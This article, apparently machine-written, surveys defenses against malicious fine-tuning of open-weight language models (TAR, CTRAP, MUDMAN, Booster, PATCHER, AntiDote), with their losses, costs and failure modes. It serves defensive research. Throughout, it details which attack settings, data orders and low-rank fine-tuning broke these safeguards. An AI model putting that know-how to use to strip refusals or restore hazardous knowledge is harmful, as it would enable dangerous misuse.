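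This probably helps explain the results of Tamirisa and colleagues. With reversed cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose only at the start of the inner loop, and the attack quickly recovered. With the entropy loss, the attacked copy eventually stayed near maximum uncertainty at every inner step. The researchers describe their aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat and high, instead of only raising its starting point. They capped the cross-entropy at ln V for this comparison, so divergence cannot account for the difference. Below the cap, though, the push to raise the loss still grows as the attack fails.

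Bounded losses also make training more stable. Deng and colleagues used SOPHON's two classifier losses in more than 200 optimization runs without seeing the jumps and invalid numbers that reversed cross-entropy had caused.

SOPHON's uniform loss has the same target as entropy but has a larger gradient when the copy gives the right token a probability near 1. If A has probability 0.97, the gradient of the uniform loss, pᵢ − 1/V, has length 0.83, while the entropy gradient has length 0.15. The uniform loss might therefore work better against attacks that make the copy very confident, but Tamirisa and colleagues did not try it.

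### Why uniform outputs are not enough

A uniform output alone does not stop an attacker. In the four-token example, the attacker's gradient on the logits is 2.5 times as large in the uniform state as in the recovered state. With Llama-3's vocabulary, the gradient entry for the correct token is −0.99999, close to its limit of −1. The attacker therefore has a strong signal about how to change the outputs. If the loss still stays flat, the cause must lie earlier in the network.

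The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh, where h is the hidden state and W is the output matrix. The attacker's gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=(p-y)\,h^{\top}\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}=W^{\top}(p-y)$$

A defender could reach maximum entropy by setting the output matrix W to zero. This would damage the model's ordinary abilities, and it would also be a poor defense because h would still contain everything the model knew about the text. The gradient on W would be large, and the attacker could train a new output matrix.

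The attack gets much harder if h is nearly the same in every context. Training W can then teach the copy how common each token is, but not which token fits a particular sentence. To learn that, the attacker has to repair the earlier layers, which will be slow if those layers pass back little useful gradient or if the gradients from different passages cancel out.

One of Tamirisa and colleagues' test attacks is consistent with this picture. They fine-tuned the biosecurity model for 1,000 steps, and its entropy stayed close to the maximum for about the first 200. The attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.001 for the correct token. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone usually has a loss of around 7 on English text, so the attacked copy may have learned little more than those frequencies. The researchers did not test this by measuring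 such a model's loss on their data. Under the same attack, a model defended with LLMU returned to a normal loss in fewer than 20 steps.

This kind of obstacle is hard to build by hand. Sondej and colleagues tried silencing the hidden states and editing weights to pass back smaller gradients, but all of these methods did worse than ordinary gradient-based unlearning. Restricting the unlearning to certain weights worked better. The best targets were the weights that switch neurons on and off in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Sondej and colleagues suggest that this works because an inactive neuron gets no gradient on its incoming or outgoing weights, so fine-tuning has trouble reviving it.

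### Preferring a refusal

For refusal, TAR uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a harmful prompt x with a refusal y_r and a harmful answer y_h, the loss on the attacked copy θ′ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

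Here π(y | x) is the probability a model gives to the whole answer y, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is a constant. The reference model is the original Llama. Its weights never change, so Tamirisa and colleagues computed its probabilities once before training and did not have to keep a second model in memory.

The loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability. Suppose the attack lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 80 and that of the harmful answer by 140. The bracket equals 60, and with β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.0025. Further training can reduce the loss on this pair by almost nothing, although the copy is now extremely unlikely to give that refusal. The probability has moved to other answers, and the loss does not prevent those from being harmful.

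TAR's refusal training looked complete while most real attacks still succeeded, possibly because both answers in a pair had become unlikely. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the attacked copy favors the refusal, so it does not show whether this happened, and Tamirisa and colleagues did not report the two probabilities separately. A defender could check by plotting the log-probability of the refusals or by sampling replies from the attacked copy during training. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on refusals would also penalize a copy that stopped giving them.

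### Making the copy collapse

A defender can also let the attack teach harmful behavior but make it ruin the model. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *CTRAP* after testing two unlearning defenses on Llama-2-7B. Both defenses slowed harmful fine-tuning at first, but after about 400 steps the attacker's loss was close to its loss on an undefended model. Yi and colleagues concluded that removing selected knowledge is not enough while the model remains good at learning.

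CTRAP stands for "collapse trap". It defines collapse as predicting one fixed token e, such as "error", whatever the text. For a reply of T tokens, the collapse loss is

$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(e\mid c_t)$$

where c_t is the prompt together with the part of the reply before token t. The defender averages this loss over many conversations.

The defender minimizes ordinary safety training loss plus this collapse loss after a simulated harmful step:

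$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The simulated step uses harmful data, but the defender measures collapse on general dialogue. TAR instead computes its entropy loss on text from the subject to be blocked. The two methods also push outputs in opposite directions, since TAR rewards high entropy and a copy that always predicts "error" has almost none. Booster, a 2024 method that needs less compute, also simulates a single step but penalizes the resulting fall in loss on harmful data.

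Yi and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning to train on 5,000 safety examples, 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary conversations, with both α and λ set to 0.1. Each step needs three gradients, and the whole run took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned the defended models on 100 to 500 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The table gives the average percentage of 1,000 test prompts for which a classifier judged the exchange harmful.

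| Model | Ordinary safety training | Best other defense tested | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.2 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.4 | 32.0 | 5.2 |

After an attack, the CTRAP model answered a sample harmful prompt with a long string of repeated "error" tokens. Harmless fine-tuning still worked about as well as on an ordinary model. Average accuracy was 93.7% for the CTRAP model and 93.0% for the ordinary model on classifying sentiment, 84.9% and 85.6% on sorting news, and 40.7% for both on school mathematics. These results matter because the objective has no term that prevents collapse during harmless fine-tuning.

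The protection weakened as the attacker used more data. On Gemma2-9B, the harmful score rose from 2.5% with 300 harmful examples to 11.3% with 500. The protection also depended on the size of the simulated step, α. In a separate test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% at α = 0.1, but 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the collapse loss. In its formulas, a collapsed model has a low collapse loss, and the defender minimizes that loss after the harmful step. But its training curves show the collapse loss rising during harmful fine-tuning, and the text presents this as evidence that the trap is working. An appendix also describes the goal as a high collapse loss. The repeated "error" output fits the formulas. The curves may show a different quantity, such as the ordinary loss on general text.

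The collapse may not last under a longer attack. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at their highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model kept most of its general ability, with average accuracy on four general tests falling only from 0.574 to 0.501.

The defense may fail because training simulates only one attack step. Real harmful answers are ordinary sentences, so every further step of the attack trains the model to write words other than "error". There is no reason to expect a defense trained against one step to withstand this. Simulating more steps and measuring collapse at each one, as TAR does with entropy, would address the problem directly but require more compute.

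*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, which tries to link the two outcomes without a fixed error token. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks oppose each other, so a step toward harmful behavior should worsen ordinary performance. The paper leaves open how SEAM would fare against attackers who pursue a specific harmful task while protecting the model's other abilities. This is a serious gap for any defense based on collapse, because an attacker who wants a useful model has good reason to do both.

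### Protecting ordinary abilities

The retain loss conflicts with all of these requirements. Matching hidden states on ordinary text helped TAR preserve general accuracy, but Sondej and colleagues saw no improvement from a similar term. They tested it on a model with only 14 million parameters and measured damage by the model's prediction loss. They note that capability benchmarks might have shown a benefit.

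A retain loss can also undo the defense. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used Circuit Breakers (RR) to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell at first, then abruptly recovered during the same run as the retain loss reversed the unlearning. They attribute this to features shared by hazardous and ordinary text, which unlearning damages and the retain loss repairs.

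Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, tries to avoid the damage in the first place. The name stands for "Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization". Like TAR, it trains a copy of the model on the forget set and applies a first-order gradient from that copy to the original weights. But it alternates single updates to the copy and the original instead of finishing a whole attack before each outer step:

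```
every n rounds:  copy ← θ
each round:
    r ← μ r + (1 − μ) ∇L_retain(θ)        running average of retain gradients
    θ ← θ − α_r r
    copy ← copy − α_c ∇L_harm(copy)
    g ← ∇L_TR(copy) ;   g ← g / ‖g‖
    set gᵢ to 0 wherever gᵢ and rᵢ have different signs
    θ ← θ − α_u g
```

The second-to-last line applies disruption masking. Suppose the gradients for three weights are g = (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) and r = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Their dot product is −0.02, so a small step along −g would slightly raise the retain loss. Masking sets the second entry of g to zero because its sign differs from r's, and the dot product becomes 0.10. After masking, the dot product can never be negative, so a small enough step cannot raise the retain loss, provided that r is an accurate estimate of that loss's gradient.

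Normalization keeps the unlearning steps the same size throughout training. Sondej and colleagues found that without it, the gradients shrank and unlearning slowed. In a test on unlearning Python code, the smallest model's loss after relearning was 8.51 with normalization and 4.80 without it. Normalization also limits one danger of reversed cross-entropy, because a growing gradient no longer produces larger steps. This may be why reversed cross-entropy gave MUDMAN its best results in the Python experiments, although negative entropy worked better for biology. Which loss works better therefore depends on the rest of the training method.

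Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. They used three models with 14 million to about one billion parameters and tuned each method over hundreds of trials. In the biology experiment, they rejected any trial that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one percentage point. Disruption masking accounted for most of the improvement over TAR. Simulating the attacker also clearly helped in this experiment, but it made no difference when they tried to unlearn cruelty, which is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge.

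The 40% figure comes from a modified version of TAR. To compare the core algorithms, Sondej and colleagues removed TAR's initial safeguard and replaced its separate inner loop with their single loop. The limit on lost accuracy also matters, since TAR's original biosecurity model lost 12.6 points on MMLU and would have failed immediately. The result is good evidence that masking helps when a developer can accept very little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether MUDMAN would beat the full TAR procedure on an eight-billion-parameter model with a looser limit.

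Masking individual weights also fails to prevent some of the damage. Sondej and Yang unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France and used a fact about Rome to decide which weights to protect. The model's recall of a fact about Madrid still suffered, because the Rome and Madrid facts did not depend on exactly the same weights. Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced the damage to the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

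Sondej and Yang argue that such damage makes unlearning easier to reverse. In 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning could usually reverse progress made after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, while earlier progress lasted. They reason that an attacker's data also contains the damaged general features, so training on it repairs them. If this holds for models trained against simulated attacks, a better retain method would improve resistance as well as usefulness. But their method, CIR, does not simulate attacks, and they did not compare it with TAR or MUDMAN.

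### How each loss fails

The table includes disruption masking, although it is a filter on updates that works with any of the losses.

| Loss or filter | What it requires | How it can fail | How the failure shows in training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | Low probability for the correct tokens | Training diverges, or the copy boosts wrong tokens that the attacker soon corrects | Jumps or invalid numbers; the attacker's loss starts high and drops within a few inner steps |
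| Maximum entropy | Equal probability for every token in forget-set text | Ordinary abilities suffer, or the attacker repairs the outputs because earlier layers still hold the knowledge | The retain loss climbs; entropy starts high but falls during the inner loop |
| Preference for refusals (DPO) | A larger gain, or smaller loss, in probability for the refusal than for the paired harmful answer | Both answers become unlikely and the copy gives a different harmful one | The win rate stays near 1 while the log-probability of refusals falls |
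| Collapse (CTRAP) | A fixed error token on general dialogue after one harmful step | Further harmful training reverses the collapse | The attacker's loss falls while the ordinary loss on general dialogue stays low or recovers |
| Hidden-state matching | Unchanged hidden states on the retain set | It restores features that hazardous text also uses | Accuracy on the forget set abruptly recovers as the retain loss improves |
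| Disruption masking | Updates that do not raise the estimated retain loss | It misses damage that the retain data does not reveal | The retain loss stays flat while the loss on other ordinary text rises |

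## Choosing which attacks to simulate

The tamper-resistance loss measures only the attacked copies of the model that the defender produces. The simulated attacks therefore serve as a training set, and the defender hopes that the protection learned from them will carry over to attacks the defender didn't simulate.

Attacks can differ in their data, data order, learning rate, optimizer, number of steps and choice of weights to update. Three options for each would give 729 different attacks, nearly one for every outer step of a TAR run on hazardous knowledge. Only the number of steps takes little extra compute to vary, because one long attack also contains the shorter ones.

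### What TAR simulated

For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues combined three data setups with two learning rates to get six attacks. The first setup uses the cell biology passages from the Pile. The second uses about 54,000 passages from Camel, a collection of biology questions and answers that language models wrote. The third starts on harmless text from the retain set and switches to cell biology partway through. The switching point follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3, whose mean is two thirds, so the attack spends on average about 43 of its 64 steps on harmless text.

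The chemical security and cybersecurity runs have no equivalent of Camel. In its place, they simulate attackers who train only on retain text.

The refusal run simulates a narrower set of attacks, with one dataset of harmful answers and three learning rates. PATCHER, a later refusal defense from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), was introduced with an even narrower set, containing only one type of attack.

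| | TAR, biosecurity | TAR, refusal | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Cell biology; Camel; retain text, then cell biology | One set of harmful answers | One set of harmful answers |
| Learning rates | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | AdamW |
| Steps | 64 | 64 | 300 |
| Weights that move | All | All | All |
| Distinct attacks | 6 | 3 | 1 |

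PATCHER's tests give some idea of how much the missing variety matters. In the standard test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attack success averaged about 21% over three sets of harmful prompts. Changing the optimizer to RMSProp raised it to 44.9%, while Muon lowered it to 4.0%, though the settings may have suited Muon badly. Success also rose as the learning rate went from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then fell at 10⁻⁴, so a defender who tried only 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ would have missed the worst case. An attack that used a preference loss to favor harmful answers over refusals succeeded more than 40% of the time. The PATCHER paper suggests simulating more learning rates, optimizers and losses.

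### Patching a known weakness

Tamirisa and colleagues added the simulated attack that switches from harmless text to cell biology after they broke earlier versions of TAR by fine-tuning on retain text and forget text in sequence. They then used all 26 test attacks, two of which are 500-step sequence attacks, to compare biosecurity models trained with and without the added attack. The table gives average WMDP accuracy in percent after the attacks. The averages for the other 24 attacks are calculated from the two averages that the paper reports.

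| Simulated attacks | Two sequence attacks | Other 24 attacks | All 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sequence attack | 58.7 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| With the sequence attack | 29.7 | 35.7 | 35.2 |

The patch nearly closed the gap it targeted, although the simulated attack was only about an eighth as long as the real ones. The other 24 attacks also lost about eight points on average. The overall average fell by 9.7 points, compared with the 2.2 points it would have fallen if the patch had helped against just the two sequence attacks. Learning to resist one kind of attack can therefore give some protection against others.

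The patched model may have gained some of its resistance by losing general ability, as happened when the weight on TAR's tamper-resistance loss went from 1 to 4. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report the general accuracy of the model without the patch, so the size of any loss is unclear. The comparison also rests on one training run of each kind.

The paper is unclear about the order of the data in the two test attacks. It labels them retain-then-forget, like the simulated version, but an appendix describes 200 steps on forget text followed by 300 on retain text. If the appendix is right, protection transferred from one order to its reverse, which would be a more impressive result. That order could also explain why the attack was so strong, since training on the forget text may leave the copy badly damaged, as TAR intends, and the harmless retain text may then repair features that hazardous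 knowledge also needs.

For PATCHER, harmful data was more effective when it came last, because ending on harmless data partly restored the model's refusals. The stronger order may therefore depend on the safeguard, so a defender who has the resources should simulate both orders.

The bigger limitation is that Tamirisa and colleagues had to find the weakness before they could fix it. They also added some of the 26 test attacks because those attacks had broken intermediate versions. A good score on such an attack is evidence that the fix worked, but much weaker evidence that the defense will resist new attacks. Even after the fix, low-rank fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates remained weak points.

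### Whether to simulate low-rank attacks

Low-rank fine-tuning is the most obvious omission from TAR's list of simulated attacks. Two of the 26 test attacks used it, with rank 16 in every linear layer.

The existing outer loop would also work for simulated LoRA attacks. The attacked copy has weights W₀ + BA, and the defender can compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss with respect to W₀ and apply it to the original model as usual. The simulation also needs less memory than one of full fine-tuning, because the attacker's optimizer tracks only the small matrices B and A, and the attacked copy can share the frozen W₀ with the original model.

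While developing MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues tried simulating low-rank attacks instead of full-parameter ones. The low-rank attacks usually worked less well, though they were sometimes competitive, and the researchers recommend considering them when memory is limited. The experiment doesn't show whether adding low-rank attacks to a set of full-parameter ones improves protection against low-rank attackers.

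That protection might make the model less useful to honest users, since many of them also rely on low-rank fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the PATCHER model scored 29.6% with full-parameter updates, 20.0% at rank 128 and 16.6% at rank 32. The PATCHER paper suggests that a model trained to be insensitive to constrained weight changes may not learn enough from a low-rank update. Training directly against low-rank attacks could make this worse. However, the comparison used the same learning rate throughout, and low-rank fine-tuning usually needs a higher one, so part of the gap may come from the learning rate rather than the defense.

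The attacks' learning rate also matters. At 10⁻⁵, low-rank attacks on the PATCHER model succeeded about as often as on a model with ordinary safety training. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they succeeded more than 60% of the time, close to the success rate of a full-parameter attack at the same learning rate. A defender who adds low-rank attacks at the learning rates chosen for full-parameter ones may therefore be training against weak attacks.

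Low-rank attacks seem worth including in a set like TAR's. They are common and already known to cause trouble, and the main argument against including them is the harm to honest users, which the defender can measure.

### Variety and repetition

Sondej and colleagues also trained several low-rank adversaries at once, but with total compute held constant, this was no better than training one. They suspect that the adversaries all learned much the same thing, which is plausible because all of them were trained on the same Python code. The result is a reason to avoid simulating near-duplicate attacks, but it provides little evidence about simulating attacks that differ substantially.

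For image models, Li, Gu and colleagues designed ResAlign to simulate a range of plausible fine-tuning configurations so that its protection would generalize to many kinds of later fine-tuning. But one well-chosen dataset can be enough for some purposes. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model prepared with school mathematics alone kept hazardous knowledge suppressed better than the other versions when the researchers fine-tuned it on news classification. That test used harmless data, so it doesn't show how many kinds of attack developers need to simulate to resist fine-tuning on hazardous text, which pushes the model in a much more specific direction.

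### Fixed lists and adversaries that learn

TAR draws its attacks from a fixed list. Henderson and colleagues' MLAC instead uses an attacker that adapts by learning its own learning rate and prediction head.

A learned learning rate costs surprisingly little. Suppose a simulated attack uses plain gradient descent with learning rate α, and let v = θ′_K − θ be its attack vector. If the gradients along the path hardly change when α does, the attacked weights move along v as α grows, and

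$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta'_K)}{\partial \alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta'_K)\cdot v$$

To adjust the attacker's step size, the defender needs one more gradient of the harmful loss and its dot product with the direction of the attack. If the dot product is negative, the loss was still falling in that direction and the attacker should take larger steps; if it is positive, the attack overshot.

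If the simulated attacks use a fixed learning rate, the model might learn to make that particular rate fail, for instance by becoming so sensitive that every step overshoots. An attacker who can lower the rate gets around this defense, so the simulated attacker can learn its rate too. However, a single learned rate follows whichever attack currently works best, and the model may lose its protection against rates the simulated attacker no longer uses. The best rate for a short simulated attack can also be wrong for a long one, because an attacker using a low rate may make little progress in 64 steps but a great deal in 5,000.

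Gradient descent cannot directly optimize discrete choices, such as whether an attack uses AdamW or RMSProp, or which dataset it trains on. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) trains a second network to produce low-rank attacks, which is more flexible than using a fixed list. A simpler compromise would be to keep a fixed list but sample the currently most successful attacks more often, giving every attack a minimum probability so that none drops out.

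Henderson and colleagues did not compare the adversary's learned learning rate with a fixed one, so it is unclear how much the learned adversary contributed to MLAC. For a language model, a list of attacks is probably a better starting point, because it is easier to inspect and its failures are easier to trace. The learning rate can still adapt within each attack on the list.

### Keeping the data apart

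The simulated attacker, the defender's loss and the final test should all use different examples. Tamirisa and colleagues held out a fifth of every forget set for the tamper-resistance loss, then pooled the held-out parts. For biosecurity, the pool contains about 12,400 passages, 88% of them from Camel. Unless the defender balances the sources, the loss mostly measures performance on Camel text, even after an attack that fine-tunes on cell biology.

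Their final tests are less separate from the simulated attacks, since most of the biosecurity attacks reuse the cell biology collection that the simulated attackers used. Henderson and colleagues separated the data more strictly for MLAC. They divided the biographies into three parts and used one to run the defense, one to supply the attacker's samples, and one to score the result.

Splitting a single dataset still leaves the parts very similar. The PATCHER experiments used separate examples for the defender, the simulated attacker and the test attacker, and also tested attacks that used two other datasets. On one set of harmful requests, PATCHER lowered attack success from 56.0% to 18.2% when the attacker used new examples from the same dataset, but only from 76.1% to 71.4% when the attacker used the less favorable of the other two. A defender should therefore reserve at least one whole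 source for the final test, and keep passages from the same document together when splitting the rest.

The order of the examples can also leak between simulated and test attacks. In TAR's first release, a bug in a data-loading library overrode the random seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues had set and used a default instead, so the test attacks went through their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After they fixed the bug, resistance at 500 steps persisted across different orders for nearly all the attacks, but resistance at 1,000 steps varied.

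### Building a set on a fixed budget

No published recipe settles which attacks to include, but these experiments suggest a workable procedure:

```
group the possible attacks into families
reserve one or two families, and one data source, for the final test
set ← a plain forget-set attack + attacks known to break this defense
train, then test every family that is not reserved
while the budget lasts:
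    add the family that does the most harm
    retrain with the same number of outer steps
    keep the addition if the worst result improves
        and general accuracy stays above a chosen minimum
attack the final model with the reserved families
```

A family should contain attacks that work in a similar way. By that standard, TAR's 26 biosecurity tests fall into about six families. Twelve tests use AdamW to update every weight on the familiar cell biology text, and differ only in learning rate, schedule or batch size. Six more change the optimizer. The remaining eight form four families of two, which use retain text alone, retain and forget text in sequence, unfamiliar hazardous text, or low-rank updates.

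The procedure looks at the worst attack family instead of the average over attacks because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, and one success barely changes the average. If both low-rank attacks went from complete failure to complete success, the average over all 26 attacks would rise by only about 3.5 points.

Adding one family at a time lets the defender measure the drawbacks of each addition. Two low-rank attacks, for example, would cut each attack's share of TAR's outer steps from about 125 to about 94. The new attacks may also pull the weights in directions that conflict with the old ones, a known problem for image classifiers trained on several kinds of input perturbation. Keeping the number of outer steps fixed ensures that gains from extra training aren't mistaken for a benefit of the new family. If possible, the defender should repeat the training with another random seed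 before trusting a difference of a few points.

Every round needs a check of the model's general accuracy and of how well it still learns harmless tasks through both full-parameter and low-rank fine-tuning. Otherwise the procedure will tend to favor additions that make the model harder to attack by making it worse.

A defender can draw the reserved families from TamperBench, a collection of nine attacks by Hossain and colleagues that includes multilingual attacks and fine-tuning that incorporates jailbreak prompts. They tune the settings separately for each attack and model, so an attack is less likely to fail only because of a poorly chosen learning rate. If a reserved family breaks the model and the defender retrains against it, that family becomes another known failure, and the next final test needs a new one.

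## Compute, memory and cheaper simulated attacks

Simulating more attacks, or longer ones, takes more computing time. TAR runs 64 steps of fine-tuning for every update to the released weights, and other methods are designed to give similar protection with less computation. Booster cuts the attack to a single step. AntiDote replaces the simulated attack with the output of a second network, and PATCHER runs a long attack but uses the result many times.

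### What TAR costs

While a simulated attack runs, the defender has to store several arrays, each as large as the model. The table estimates their sizes for a model with eight billion weights, at two or four bytes per number.

| What the defender stores | Model-sized arrays | At 2 bytes | At 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under attack | 1 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Current gradient | 1 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
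| State of the attacker's optimizer | 2 | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| State of the defender's optimizer | 2 | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Saved starting weights | 1 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Running total of tamper-resistance gradients | 1 | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Total | 8 | 128 GB | 256 GB |

Ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning needs only the memory listed in the first three rows, so TAR roughly doubles the requirement. Keeping the retain loss's reference model in memory adds another 16 to 32 GB. The estimates exclude activations, the intermediate results that stay in memory until the gradient has been calculated.

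Tamirisa and colleagues fitted TAR onto eight 80 GB GPUs by splitting the arrays into eight parts, one for each GPU. By the estimate above, each part takes 16 to 32 GB. To run a layer, the GPUs send one another their parts of its weights, use the complete layer and delete what they received. The GPUs then add together the gradients they calculated, and each keeps only the part for its own weights.

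The defender's optimizer isn't used during a simulated attack, so the researchers moved its state to the computer's main memory, which frees roughly 4 to 8 GB on each GPU. Adding up the tamper-resistance gradients during the attack also saves memory. With a small model, a defender could instead average the 16 losses and calculate one gradient at the end, but would have to keep the activations from all 16 measurements until then. The running total needs no extra communication between GPUs, because each GPU updates its own part of it.

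A hazardous-knowledge run takes 48,000 attack steps (750 × 64), as many as 96 of the 500-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues used for testing. The tamper-resistance and retain gradients bring the total to 60,750 gradient calculations.

The whole defense would take roughly 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and one test attack would take less than seven minutes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so if every batch has 64 passages of 256 tokens, the defense takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations and the attack about 4 × 10¹⁷. These times assume the GPUs run at 40% of their maximum speed. Real runs are probably slower, since the GPUs also spend time exchanging data.

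Thirteen hours is trivial for a company that can pretrain a model. By the same rule, pretraining Llama 3 8B on some 15 trillion tokens took about 15,000 times as much computation as the defense. Computing time becomes a problem when the defender wants to simulate longer attacks, which Tamirisa and colleagues found to give longer-lasting protection. Simulating 500 steps instead of 64 would raise the estimate to more than four days. A model with 70 billion weights would also need more memory than eight such GPUs can hold, because the arrays in the table would take up 1.1 TB even at two bytes per number.

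### Booster

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different setting, in which a company fine-tunes its model on customers' data and some customers slip in harmful examples. All of the defensive training happens before the customer's data arrives, so a developer can also apply it to open-weight models.

Let f(w) be the ordinary safety-training loss, measured on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and let h(w) be the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. Booster minimizes

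$$f(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is the amount by which one harmful training step lowers the harmful loss. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives every simulated step the same length α, however steep the loss is. One update looks like this:

```
g_f ← ∇f(w)                          on a batch of refusals
g_1 ← ∇h(w)                          on a batch of harmful answers
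g_2 ← ∇h(w − α · g_1/‖g_1‖)          on the same harmful answers
w   ← w − η [ g_f + λ (g_1 − g_2) ]
```

Like TAR, Booster uses a first-order approximation and treats the attacker's step as a constant. The approximation does less damage here. Writing u for the direction of the harmful gradient and H for the Hessian of h, a small step gives

$$\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w-\alpha u)\approx\alpha H u$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of α‖∇h(w)‖. Booster therefore trains the model to have a small harmful gradient, using the kind of information about the attacker's gradient that TAR's approximation discards. The argument holds only while the gradient's direction stays nearly the same over the step, so it weakens for a large α. It also weakens as training succeeds, because a very small gradient can change direction quickly.

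Huang and colleagues first tried to raise the harmful loss after the simulated step, as MLAC does, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word. Booster penalizes only the amount by which the simulated step lowers the harmful loss, so the loss itself doesn't have to be high. The finished model began the attack with a lower harmful loss than an ordinary safety-trained model, but its loss fell more slowly and was higher than the ordinary model's after 2,000 steps.

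Training used low-rank fine-tuning on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers, with λ = 5 and α = 0.1. The test attack, also low-rank, made 20 passes over 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. After the attack, the defended Llama2-7B gave harmful replies to 8.3% of test prompts, compared with 33.7% for the version with ordinary safety training. The defense reduced this share from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma2-9B. It was less effective when the attack used more data. With 2,500 attack examples, the defended Llama model gave harmful replies to 50.9% of prompts, compared with 75.3% for the undefended one.

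Each update needs three gradients instead of one. Training took 1.86 hours and 57.9 GB of memory, compared with 0.54 hours and 49.3 GB for ordinary safety training.

Those figures leave out the search for good settings, and Booster's results depend heavily on them. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased harmful replies from 8.3% to 72.4%, far worse than the 31.8% with no simulated step. With the penalty weight λ at 20, 5.2% of replies were harmful, compared with 23.4% at 50 and 77.2% at 100. A developer should plan for several runs. Harmful data is less of an obstacle, since 50 examples worked about as well as 5,000, although 20 were too few.

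A more serious limitation is that Booster withstands only some kinds of attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PATCHER, tests Booster against full-parameter fine-tuning. After searching over 16 combinations of settings, the researchers got an attack success rate of 57.4% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training. Booster's protection also weakened when Zloczower and colleagues ran longer low-rank attacks.

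The two groups report conflicting effects on honest users. Huang and colleagues found that their Llama model learned school mathematics slightly better than the undefended one, scoring 18.1% against 16.1%. The PATCHER tests used the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and low-rank fine-tuning at rank 32, on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. There, a Booster model scored only 8.0%, while the ordinary safety-trained model scored 16.0%.

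### AntiDote

Sanyal and colleagues replace fine-tuning in the inner loop with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. This adversary produces a low-rank patch for the defended model in a single pass.

The defended model first processes a harmful prompt. The hypernetwork takes the activations from one of the model's layers and uses attention to combine the most relevant ones into a summary. It then calculates two small matrices from the summary, U of size r × d_in and V of size d_out × r, where d_in and d_out are the layer's input and output dimensions. Adding VU to the layer's weight matrix completes the attack. Layers come in several sizes, so the hypernetwork has a shared core with separate input and output parts for each size.

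The two sides take turns training for k updates each. Both objectives depend on how strongly the patched model prefers a harmful answer y_h to a safe answer y_s:

$$d=\ln\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{adv}}(y_s\mid x)$$

The hypernetwork maximizes ln σ(d). The defender minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma(-d)+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_CE is the next-token loss on harmless data and L_KL penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's. The defender calculates these last two terms with the patch removed. It trains only its own low-rank addition to the model and leaves the original weights frozen.

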